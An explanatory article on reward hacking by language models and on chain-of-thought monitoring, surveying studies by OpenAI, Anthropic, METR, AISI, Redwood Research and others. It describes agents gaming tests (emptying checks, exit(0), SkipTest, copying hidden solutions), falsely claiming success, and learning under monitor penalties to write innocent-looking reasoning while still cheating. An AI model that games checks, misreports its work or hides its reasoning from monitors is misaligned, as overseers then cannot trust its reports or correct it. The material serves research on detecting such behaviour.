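# Making language models show their work so that cheating can be caught

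## What reward hacking is and why the answer alone does not reveal it

A machine-learning system is reward hacking when it earns a high training or test score in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task they set. Researchers also call this cheating, though the word need not imply intent to deceive. Language models are prone to it because developers train them on work that a program can score without a person reading it, such as mathematics and computer programming. A program that checks only results gives a faked result the same score as a real one.

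### How an outcome reward produces cheating

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Given a text, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, then usually add reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. A reward that depends only on the final result is called an outcome reward.

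Suppose a developer asks a coding agent (a language model that can open files and run commands) to fix a function that counts the days between two dates but gets leap years wrong. A test in the project calls the function with 28 February and 1 March 2024 and checks that the result is 2. The agent can correct the leap-year rule, or it can replace the check in the test file with a line that prints "passed". Either way, the test run ends without an error, the agent gets the same reward, and its closing message can read "Fixed the leap-year bug, all tests pass."

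Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, set up almost exactly this situation. They trained two small open models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on LeetCode programming puzzles. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and code that passed every test earned 3 more. The models were allowed to overwrite the test function, though no prompt suggested doing so. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same puzzle and gives attempt $i$, with total reward $r_i$, an "advantage"

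$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that attempt more probable and a negative one makes them less so, in proportion to its size.

In a group of eight attempts at the date function, seven might be honest but wrong. They compile but fail the test, and earn 0.5 each. The eighth rewrites the test and earns 3.5. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.99, so the cheating attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each honest failure about −0.38. A correct repair in place of the cheat would have got the same +2.65, so the formula does not distinguish between them. The update also pushes the model away from its seven honest attempts.

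Wu and Tang observed a less direct path to cheating than this arithmetic suggests. In about the first ten training steps, many attempts already rewrote the tests, but the new tests contained real checks, which the model's own code failed. Between roughly steps 10 and 25, the models went back to trying to solve the puzzles, with little success because the puzzles were of medium and high difficulty. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements, and this behavior dominated the rest of training. The pattern held for both models across five random seeds. On easier puzzles, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to cheating. When the researchers capped the number of correct solutions that could count towards an update, the return to cheating came sooner. These results suggest that cheating took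 over when honest solutions earned reward too rarely.

Locking the test file would stop only one shortcut. Wu and Tang acknowledge that this is simpler than anything they propose, and present their set-up as a stress test rather than a picture of normal practice. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) says the usual training environment for coding agents consists of a copy of a public software project from before a bug was fixed, a description of the bug, and hidden tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. Known cheats there include deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, and exiting early with a signal of success. The paper focuses on agents that recover the known solution from the environment, which often contains a copy of the whole project.

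That last case is the hardest to detect from the answer alone. The submitted patch may be the same fix that the project's human developers wrote, so it is correct, and a reviewer who reads every line will find nothing wrong with it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes the general point that tests can verify that a patch passes, but not that legitimate engineering produced it. Better tests would catch the emptied date check or the memorised outputs, but not a correct answer that the agent copied, because the fault lies in how the agent got it.

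### A measurement that turned on cheating

A copied fix may be harmless to the person who wanted the bug gone, but it is a problem for someone who needs to know what the model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, reports a "50% time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human needs, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the estimate comes from over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and that METR normally counts a run that breaks the rules as a failure.

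In June 2026 METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before release. The detected rate of cheating was the highest of any public model METR had run on its standard agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon then depended on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
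|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The largest estimate is at least 23 times the smallest, and each way of handling the cheating runs is flawed. Counting a cheat as a failure understates the model's ability when it could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't demonstrated. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which were already scarce. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

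METR called none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still had to judge whether the model could fully automate AI research, and concluded that the model could not. That may well be right, but the conclusion no longer rested on METR's own test. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result. In the title of a wider METR update that November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

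Other testers have found the same behaviour. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking exercises in which a model must find a hidden string while following stated rules. According to The Decoder, all five models tried to break the rules, in between 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated reviewer misses some cases. Rates also vary with the tasks chosen. On CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, they range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

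A low or falling rate of detected cheating would not show that a model is honest either. METR took some comfort from the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated overtly, because OpenAI's monitoring and its own had evidently caught it. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. Telling an honest model from one that hides its cheating takes evidence about how the model produced its answers.

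### What there is to inspect

A model can leave three kinds of evidence about how it reached an answer. Modern reasoning models write a chain of thought, which is text they produce for their own use before answering or between actions. Agents also leave a record of their actions, including the files they opened and the commands they ran. Many tasks also require submitted work, meaning steps, proofs or reports that the model includes in its answer. Submitted work can look just like a chain of thought, but the model writes it for a reader, often a grader, so training may reward the model for making it look convincing.

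Activations, the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes text, can carry usable information about cheating. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, recorded the activations for each sentence, and averaged the differences to get a "shortcut direction". They then scored each attempt at a puzzle by how far its activations pointed along that direction. The scores separated cheating attempts from the rest with an AUC of 97.0, which means that a randomly chosen cheating attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen non-cheating one 97% of the time. Control directions for wordiness, formality and code style had AUCs of 51 to 57, close to the 50 expected by chance. The test covered only two small models and one blatant cheat, so it shows that the signal can exist but is weak evidence of how well it would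 work elsewhere.

A monitor is a second model, or a person, that reads a model's reasoning, its actions or both and flags cheating. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the actions and final answers, only the chain of thought, or everything. Monitors limited to actions and answers did only moderately well. Those that saw only the chain of thought did much better, and those that saw everything generally did best.

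For the date function, an action log would be enough because it shows the edit to the test file. It would be much less useful if the agent added an odd special case to the function itself, because a reader would have to work out whether the case reflects a real calendar rule or just the one input the test uses. The chain of thought may explain why the agent added the case, but it may also leave this out. Guan and colleagues found that monitoring did miss some cases where a tool was broken and the model claimed to have done the work anyway. They suggest that such a simple lie needs no reasoning beforehand. AISI reports that the models it tested often did not reason about their cheating in the chain of thought. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

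### Legible, faithful, monitorable

People who call a chain of thought "good" or "transparent" may mean any of three things, and a text can have one without the others.

Written reasoning is legible if a reader or a weaker model can follow and check it. It is faithful if it reflects what caused the answer. Suppose the date agent writes, "The leap-year rule is off by one. I will correct it and run the tests," and then empties the test. Its reasoning is legible but not faithful. If it instead records its plan to empty the test in a private shorthand, the reasoning may be faithful, but nobody can read it.

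Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can tell misbehaviour from honest work using the evidence the model leaves. It depends on both the model and the monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of honest reasoning written in French for a monitor that knows no French. A monitor can fail because information is missing or because it is unreadable. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats missing information as a failure of faithfulness and unreadable information as a failure of legibility.

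A monitor does not need complete faithfulness. A model that multiplies two long numbers may leave out the line "2 × 2 = 4", which is part of the real computation, but any monitor that knows this fact can still follow the work. Similarly, an agent that writes only "easiest to make the test print passed" omits nearly everything about why it chose that course, but still reveals that it is cheating. OpenAI's researchers therefore argue that monitorability is the property to measure, especially since faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure directly. Their argument is sound for catching known kinds of misconduct, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to learn why a model behaves as it does, or who does not yet know what to look for.

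To measure monitorability, an experimenter must know which runs involved cheating. One way to find out is to set an impossible coding task, such as writing a program with an unachievable running time. If the tests pass, the model must have subverted them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measures cheating before and after training with ImpossibleBench, which works on a similar principle. The benchmark's tests contradict the task description, so a model can pass them only by cheating or special-casing the tests.

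Influence is harder to establish than sabotage because no one can tell from outside which individual answers a hint caused. Guan and colleagues consider a four-choice question with a hint such as "a professor has indicated the answer is D". Without the hint, a guessing model picks D 25% of the time. Suppose that with the hint it follows the advice in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, so it picks D 85% of the time. The hint's true share of the D answers is 80/85, or 94%. But the experimenter sees only the 60-point rise from 25% to 85%, and so can attribute at least 60/85 of the D answers, or 71%, to the hint. The researchers therefore give a monitor a full detection score if it flags at least 71% of the D answers.

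### Scoring a monitor

Guan and colleagues score monitors with a quantity they call g-mean squared:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of honest runs that it clears. Experiments with hints use an adapted version. A monitor that flags 90% of cheating runs and clears 95% of honest runs scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. One that flags runs by coin flip scores 0.25, and one that flags everything, or nothing, scores 0.

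Suppose the date agent runs 10,000 times and empties the test in 2% of the runs. The monitor flags 180 of the 200 cheating runs and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 honest runs, which is 490. Of the 670 alarms, 27% are real. If the agent cheated in half its runs, the same monitor would raise 4,500 true alarms and 250 false ones, so 95% would be real. The share is higher because cheating is more common, while the monitor's error rates are the same.

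This is why the researchers rejected more familiar measures. Accuracy, the share of runs judged correctly, would favour a useless monitor. At a 2% cheating rate, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 98% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the monitor above. F1, which combines the share of cheats caught with the share of alarms that are real, rises from 0.41 to 0.92 between the two cases although the monitor has not changed, while G-mean squared stays at 0.855. Since models differ in how often they cheat, comparing them by accuracy or F1 would mix up how often they cheat with how easy their cheating is to spot.

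This score can hide a difference in false alarms. A monitor that catches 95% of cheats and clears 90% of honest runs also scores 0.855, but in the example where 2% of runs are cheats, it raises 980 false alarms, twice as many as the earlier monitor. Whether that is tolerable depends on who has to check them and how much harm a missed cheat would do. Guan and colleagues report anecdotally that false alarms have not been a great burden when they monitor OpenAI's internal coding agents for deception.

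### Routes to the work behind an answer

Researchers have tried to get at this evidence in three broad ways. Some work with what the model writes. They train the model to admit its shortcuts, grade each step of its submitted work, or have a monitor read its chain of thought, as OpenAI did with a coding agent in 2025. Others examine the network after training. They search its activations for signs of a shortcut and then try to remove what they find. One tool for this search is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few recognisable features. A third group builds the system from separable parts, so that one model or program passes a readable intermediate result to the next, or so that a person can inspect and remove a component of the network.

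Reading the chain of thought requires access to the raw text, reading activations requires access to the network itself, and developers have to choose a separable design before training begins. These approaches may also require extra computation, weaken performance or wrongly flag honest runs. The date agent's employer most needs to know where a method fails, and in particular whether it still works on a shortcut that nobody thought to look for.

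## OpenAI's coding agent and the effect of punishing its written thoughts

In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues report two experiments on a coding agent. In the first, a second language model read the agent's chain of thought and caught far more cheating than it could from the agent's actions alone. In the second, the researchers used that model's verdicts to punish the agent during training, and the agent kept cheating but mostly stopped mentioning it in its chain of thought.

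### What the monitor caught

The agent was a reasoning model in the same class as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. For each task, it received a software project with some of the code missing and instructions to make all the unit tests pass (short programs that each check one piece of code). The agent alternated between reasoning and actions such as viewing or editing a file.

During training, two hacks spread to nearly every environment. The blogger thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, identifies them as `exit(0)`, which ends a program immediately and signals success, and `SkipTest`, which makes the testing software skip a test. Neither depends on what the missing code should do, which is presumably why both worked almost everywhere. The rate of hacking rose sharply each time the agent discovered one of these hacks, and fell only after staff noticed the hack and patched the bug by hand.

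Other hacks took more ingenuity. In one case the agent found compiled files left in the project by accident, turned them back into readable code and took the solution from them. In another, it hadn't seen the tests, so it wrote code to search the project for the test file at run time and pick out the value the test expected.

The monitor was GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI chat model prompted to look for cheating. The researchers compared two versions, one that saw only the agent's edits and commands and one that also saw its reasoning. OpenAI presents the results as a chart without percentages. The monitor that saw the reasoning caught nearly everything the other one did, plus many hacks it missed. The agent often stated its plans bluntly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". The researchers expect the gap between the two monitors to grow as agents write more code, since a deliberate bug in 10,000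 new lines is very hard to find by reading the code.

The chart counts only hacks that at least one of the two monitors flagged, so it would omit a hack that appeared in neither the reasoning nor the visible actions. It is also odd, as thezvi remarks, that the action-only monitor struggled with commands as conspicuous as `exit(0)`. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap between the monitors. But Guan and colleagues later found that monitors that read the reasoning also outperformed action-only monitors across a wider set of tests, so the advantage probably does not come from one badly prompted monitor.

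### Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward

If an agent writes "Let's hack" before it hacks, penalizing that thought might make it hack less. To test this, the researchers trained one agent on the ordinary reward and another on a reward that dropped whenever the monitor flagged its chain of thought. In this experiment the monitor saw only the reasoning, so that the researchers could study the effect of supervising it in isolation. The task contained a simple hack that was easy to detect by other means, according to thezvi, so they could count the cheating that the monitor missed.

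The penalty helped at first: the agent completed more tasks honestly than the baseline agent and cheated no more often. Later in training it began to write harmless-looking reasoning and then cheat. It cheated less than the baseline agent but still fairly often, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

Two examples from OpenAI show the change. The baseline agent wrote that it could skip all the tests by adding a few lines to a configuration file, and then added them. The penalised agent began its reasoning with "Nothing problematic here" and discussed at some length whether a counter in the program should go up when a new build starts. It then replaced the line of the test that checked the counter with `pass`, a Python command that does nothing. It came closest to disclosing this when it wrote that the fix might be a "test adapted to behavior". A reward hack like this, which the chain of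 thought does not mention, is called an unverbalized hack.

The deleted check was visible in the edit itself, and the researchers acknowledge that the agent could avoid detection only because the monitor had no access to its actions. The experiment therefore shows that the chain of thought stopped being useful evidence once the reward depended on it, but not that a model can evade a monitor with access to both its thoughts and its actions.

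The researchers also tried leaving the monitor out of training and using it afterwards to discard answers whose reasoning it flagged. This avoids pressuring the model to conceal cheating, but they describe the results as mixed, and thezvi thinks the method did not help much.

### Why the reward favours silence

The penalty depends on what the monitor flags, and the monitor can flag only what the agent writes. If passing the tests earns 1 and a flag costs $\lambda$, then

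$$\text{expected reward} = P(\text{tests pass}) - \lambda \, P(\text{monitor flags the reasoning}).$$

Suppose the tasks are hard, so that honest work passes the tests 10% of the time while cheating always does. Suppose also that the monitor flags 95% of the cheats the agent announces, 5% of those it does not, and no honest work. With $\lambda = 1$, the expected rewards are:

| What the agent does | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
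|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Without the penalty, announced and unannounced cheating earn the same reward, so the reward gives the agent no reason to hide anything. With the penalty, announced cheating earns less than honest work, but unannounced cheating still earns far more than either. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 would cut the reward for unannounced cheating only to 0.75. Improving the agent's odds of succeeding honestly would do more to discourage unannounced cheating, as would a check that did not rely on the agent's own words.

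The same figures suggest that the penalty helped at first because an agent that has always announced its hacks rarely produces a silent one. When training makes announced cheating less likely, honest attempts replace some of it. But once a silent cheat occurs, it earns almost the full reward, and training makes every token of that attempt more likely, including the harmless-looking reasoning. thezvi gives much the same explanation, that fooling the monitor is the best solution but takes longer to find than not cheating.

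### The rule, and how strictly to take it

Many researchers concluded that developers should not train on the signal they use for detection. In thezvi's version of the rule, which has no exceptions, a developer may train on a model's final output but never on the method that produced it or on the findings of any technique for inspecting that method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, had argued in 2022, before the experiment, that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

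OpenAI's own advice was milder. It advised developers of the most advanced models against "strong" pressure on the chain of thought, noted that light pressure had made its agent both more capable and better behaved, and urged extreme caution even with light pressure. The stricter rule is safer in practice. The researchers could see when light pressure became too much because they had a separate way to count the cheating. In ordinary training, developers may have no such count. They would see only that the monitor was raising fewer alarms, which could mean either that the model was cheating less or that it was hiding its cheating.

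Even the strict rule is hard to keep, because developers usually act on what they learn from a monitor. OpenAI's staff, for example, patched the two widespread hacks after noticing them. If developers close only the loopholes that a monitor reveals, training may gradually favour the loopholes that the monitor misses. The researchers said they had found no evidence of this so far.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview described a way to limit the problem. When the company's monitors find a reward hack, staff look for the faulty reward or environment that caused it and repair it. For subtler faults, they build a small test that recreates the problem, use it to develop a fix, and then train on separate data. They don't use the monitors themselves in developing the fix or in training, so the monitors remain an independent check.

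In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that written reasoning is worth protecting. The paper has about forty authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. They give two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal misbehaviour.

One reason is that hard tasks require a model to write out its thinking. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information upwards through a stack of layers for each token. A result that forms in the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes it down as a token and reads that token on the next pass. A long calculation in which each step depends on the last must therefore go through the text at some point. The other reason is that models often write out their thinking even when they don't need to.

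Korbak and colleagues do not claim that a model that needs to reason in writing will do so honestly. It might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, or use words in ways that nobody else can follow. Many reward hacks also need very little reasoning. Emptying a test takes one short edit, so a monitor that catches it through the chain of thought relies on the model's habit of writing down its thoughts, which a penalty can train away. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, likewise expects training against the chain of thought to weaken this habit more than it weakens the need to reason in writing.

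The position paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. But the paper also says that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if grading the reasoning made a model much better behaved. It warns against firm commitments to preserve chains of thought exactly as they are, because these could rule out better safety methods. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic separately cautioned that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of the chain of thought even if nobody had ever trained on its reasoning.

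### What the rule costs

A chain of thought that nobody has trained to be presentable may contain offensive or dangerous material. OpenAI's answer is to hide the raw text from users and have a separate model summarize it or remove the objectionable parts. Users then can't check the reasoning themselves. Korbak and colleagues point out that users who could see the reasoning might report problems, but also that a company that showed it would face pressure to make it look safe. They make no recommendation. As a compromise, thezvi proposes that a checking model show users the full text when it is fit to show and a summary otherwise.

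The drawback for graders is less obvious and probably greater. Under the rule, a grader must decide which attempts to reward without seeing the chain of thought. If an agent copies a known fix and says so in its reasoning, the monitor can alert the staff, but the attempt still earns as much reward as if the agent had done the work. The developer has to repair the task, which may not happen until the hack is widespread, as Baker's team found with two hacks. A developer can still grade submitted work such as a written proof. Some designs also have one model reason and another write the answer, so that training for better answers puts less pressure on the reasoning.

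### When developers broke the rule by accident

Even companies that meant to keep graders away from the chain of thought found it difficult. In its April 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. In some cases that code included preference models, which score text by how much people would probably like it. The error affected three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also occurred in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

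Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how the model reasons. In one test, it replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This is evidence that the model was not hiding a private code in its wording, but the test could not show whether it had learned to leave things out. Another test measures whether a model can carry out a secret task unnoticed. In runs with long chains of thought, the success rate was about 3.8%, up from about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes.

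Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as one of three such incidents. An earlier error had exposed the chain of thought in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because of a misunderstanding inside the company about whether this mattered. The post suggests that checking what the reward code received in 100 random episodes could have caught the 8% error. The chance that such a sample includes at least one affected episode is $1 - 0.92^{100}$, or over 99.9%, but for an error that affects 0.01% of episodes it is only about 1%. An automatic check would work better for rare errors. It would change only the chain of thought in a recorded episode and test whether the reward changed.

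Anthropic later found more leaks. Its August 2026 risk report, quoted at length in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimates that reasoning leaked in 5.1% of the episodes used to train Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, and under 0.3% for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The company admitted that it had more than once believed almost all the leaks were gone and then discovered others. According to thezvi, Anthropic now believes the leaks made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor.

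In its post on Anthropic, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. It had built a system to detect training on chains of thought, and when it checked past training, it found that some grader models had been able to read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts.

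OpenAI let outsiders at Redwood Research read a draft and revised it in response to their criticisms. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes three kinds of evidence in OpenAI's favour:

- OpenAI compared the scores from graders that could see the reasoning with the scores from graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning and had slightly different prompts.
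- The models' monitorability scores, on the tests that Guan and colleagues developed, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the score. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In several experiments OpenAI graded chains of thought on purpose, and the properties it measured did not change. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than the accident had in any released model.

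OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects. The reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused.

Much of the remaining 20% comes from the limits of the comparison between graders. If two graders that cannot see the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts, the comparison could easily miss an effect on 1% of scores. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and gets a lower score only in those attempts. That would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 attempts in a million (the review gives ten times as many because of a misplaced decimal point). Over a large enough training run, the model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals. Its monitorability score would not change, because the tests behind it measure other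 things.

The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%. Even then, a monitor would probably catch the model planning a harmful act, but OpenAI would have lost an early sign that the model had bad goals. The size of the risk also depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI does, which is a trade secret, and on several assurances that it gave without publishing the evidence. A reader who trusts OpenAI will find the case reasonable, but the reviewer calls it "absolutely not convincing" for anyone who suspects the company of picking favorable evidence.

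### Training that never grades the reasoning

Greenblatt believes that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, but he doubts that the accidents are the main reason. He suspects that Claude models do not sharply separate their private reasoning from their answers, so training that makes the answers look good also changes the reasoning. If he is right, keeping graders away from the chain of thought is not enough to protect it. Two studies from 2026 tested how rewarding only the output affects monitorability, and their results conflict.

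In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion weights, on mathematics, programming, science and instruction following, where the answer must obey stated constraints. They rewarded only correctness and format. They then tested the models mainly on questions containing hints, as Guan and colleagues had done, and scored the results with g-mean squared.

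Monitorability usually rose quickly and then levelled off. With all four kinds of training data, the score rose by 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 in the next 500. With mathematics alone, it rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04, and with science alone it rose by only 0.06. The early figures are slightly inflated, because each one compares the starting score with the highest score in the first 300 steps. The larger model became less monitorable on programming questions when it trained on science.

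Instruction-following data helped most. The highest scores, 0.64 for the larger model and 0.57 for the smaller, came from training on the other subjects first and then on instruction-following. These runs lasted 1,200 steps instead of 800, so the extra training may explain part of the higher scores. Xiong and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gains and found that the more monitorable models gave less varied responses and paid more attention to the prompt, but their answers did not depend more heavily on the written reasoning. When the hint is part of the prompt, closer attention to the prompt could by itself lead a model to mention the hint more often.

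In October 2026 Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied rewards that were wrong. They trained three open models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion weights, on three tasks. Each model trained once with a reward that matched the instructions and once with a faulty one:

- In the length task, the prompt set a word limit, and the faulty reward paid only for answers that exceeded it.
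- In the judging task, the model scored two responses that people had rated as equally good. The faulty reward paid for favouring whichever came from Google's Gemini over one from Claude.
- In the coding task, the faulty reward paid for programs that passed at least one of ten tests and failed at least one.

A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the task and chain of thought and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated goal. The table shows the range across the three models at the end of training.

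| Task | Hack rate, correct reward | Hack rate, faulty reward | Monitor's score for detecting hacks | Monitor's score for detecting the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.08–0.31 | 0.30–0.34 |
| Judging | 0% | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 | 0.01–0.04 |
| Coding | 11–15% | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 | 0.01–0.26 |

Both scores are versions of g-mean squared. The hack-detection score adjusts for hacks that would have happened anyway. This matters in the coding task because an honest program with a bug also passes some tests and fails others. On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the length task, models wrote up to three times the permitted number of words while their reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", so the monitor had nothing to judge. A stronger monitor improved the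 scores by only about 0.1.

The paper's title claims that a faulty reward degrades monitorability, which is slightly more than the measurements show. The scores stayed low while hacking increased, but Yan and Hewitt do not show that a monitor could once have read these particular hacks in the reasoning and later could not. The result is still worrying, because nobody had graded or penalised the reasoning.

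The two studies are compatible because they test different things. Xiong and colleagues rewarded correct answers and later put a temptation into the prompt, where the model could read and mention it. Yan and Hewitt put the temptation into the reward. Their models never saw a description of the reward and learned to satisfy it through changes to their weights, while still writing reasoning about the prompt. Yan and Hewitt also removed the word limit from the prompt, so that it no longer conflicted outright with the reward, and the average score for detecting hacks barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19. The studies used different models and monitors, so their scores are not directly comparable.

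OpenAI's coding agent also had a faulty reward and ungraded reasoning, yet it stated its hacks in that reasoning. The most likely reason is that it often had to find a weakness in an unfamiliar project, which takes planning, while a model can learn to write too much or to favour Gemini without planning anything. If so, ungraded reasoning reveals more about hacks that a model has to work out than about those that training has made automatic.

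Yan and Hewitt also tried to restore the missing information. They gave another language model some outputs from training, with their rewards, and asked it to describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained the original model again. In half of the attempts, they put this description into the prompt but removed it before updating the weights, so that the model learned to mention the reward without being told about it. The share of hacks that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%, and one model now wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution."

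Developers can use the method without knowing the hack in advance, but it does little to stop hacking. The average hack rate fell only from 87% to 79%, mostly because of one model on the length task. The method also caused false alarms. On the judging task, the description of the correct reward included an instruction to aim for a tie regardless of quality, and the monitor then flagged models that were behaving correctly.

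## TRACE and the cheat whose reasoning looks innocent

Yan and Hewitt's monitor often failed because the reasoning barely mentioned what the model was rewarded for. Cheating is even harder to detect when a model takes a shortcut and then writes a complete derivation that looks legitimate. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) call this implicit reward hacking.

In the paper's example, a model must count the ways to arrange seven books on a shelf under certain rules. The problem is numbered 48, which is also the correct answer. The model reasons sensibly about which books have to stand together and arrives at 2! × 2! × 3! × 4, then writes that this equals 48, when it actually equals 96. The model took its answer from the problem number and made the derivation fit. The solution looks competent and the result is right, so a monitor would have to redo the multiplication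 to notice the error.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

Researchers at Anthropic were already looking for reasoning of this kind in 2023. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered a model's chain of thought and checked whether its answer changed. If the answer stays the same however the text is altered, the text probably did not produce it. They tested a model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of thought averaged about four sentences, which is very short by today's standards.

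Their truncation test cuts the chain of thought after each sentence and asks the model to answer immediately. On a set of algebra problems, the full chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, and its early answers seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences of the chain. On three sets of school science questions, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time, so the model's answers were mostly determined before it wrote any reasoning.

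In the mistake test, a second model inserts an error into the first model's reasoning, and the first model continues from there. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. When the second model changed 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%. This is good evidence that it was using the text. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or spotted the error. According to *RFEval* (2026), models are especially likely to correct an inserted error silently when a problem has one right answer.

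The paraphrase test rewords the reasoning to destroy any information hidden in the choice of words. Accuracy barely changed, so the model was probably not relying on a private code. Anthropic's later test on Mythos Preview used the same idea.

These tests show whether a model depends on its reasoning, but not whether the reasoning is sound. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a model may need its written work to reach the answer even when the derivation is wrong. Lanham and colleagues also measured averages over many questions, but a developer looking for cheating needs to judge each answer.

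### How TRACE scores a single answer

TRACE, short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, turns the truncation test into a detector. It measures how much of its written reasoning a model needed, without training the model to mention its shortcuts as other researchers do. It assumes that models cheat when cheating takes less effort than solving the problem. The length of the reasoning doesn't indicate effort, because a cheating model can write as much as an honest one.

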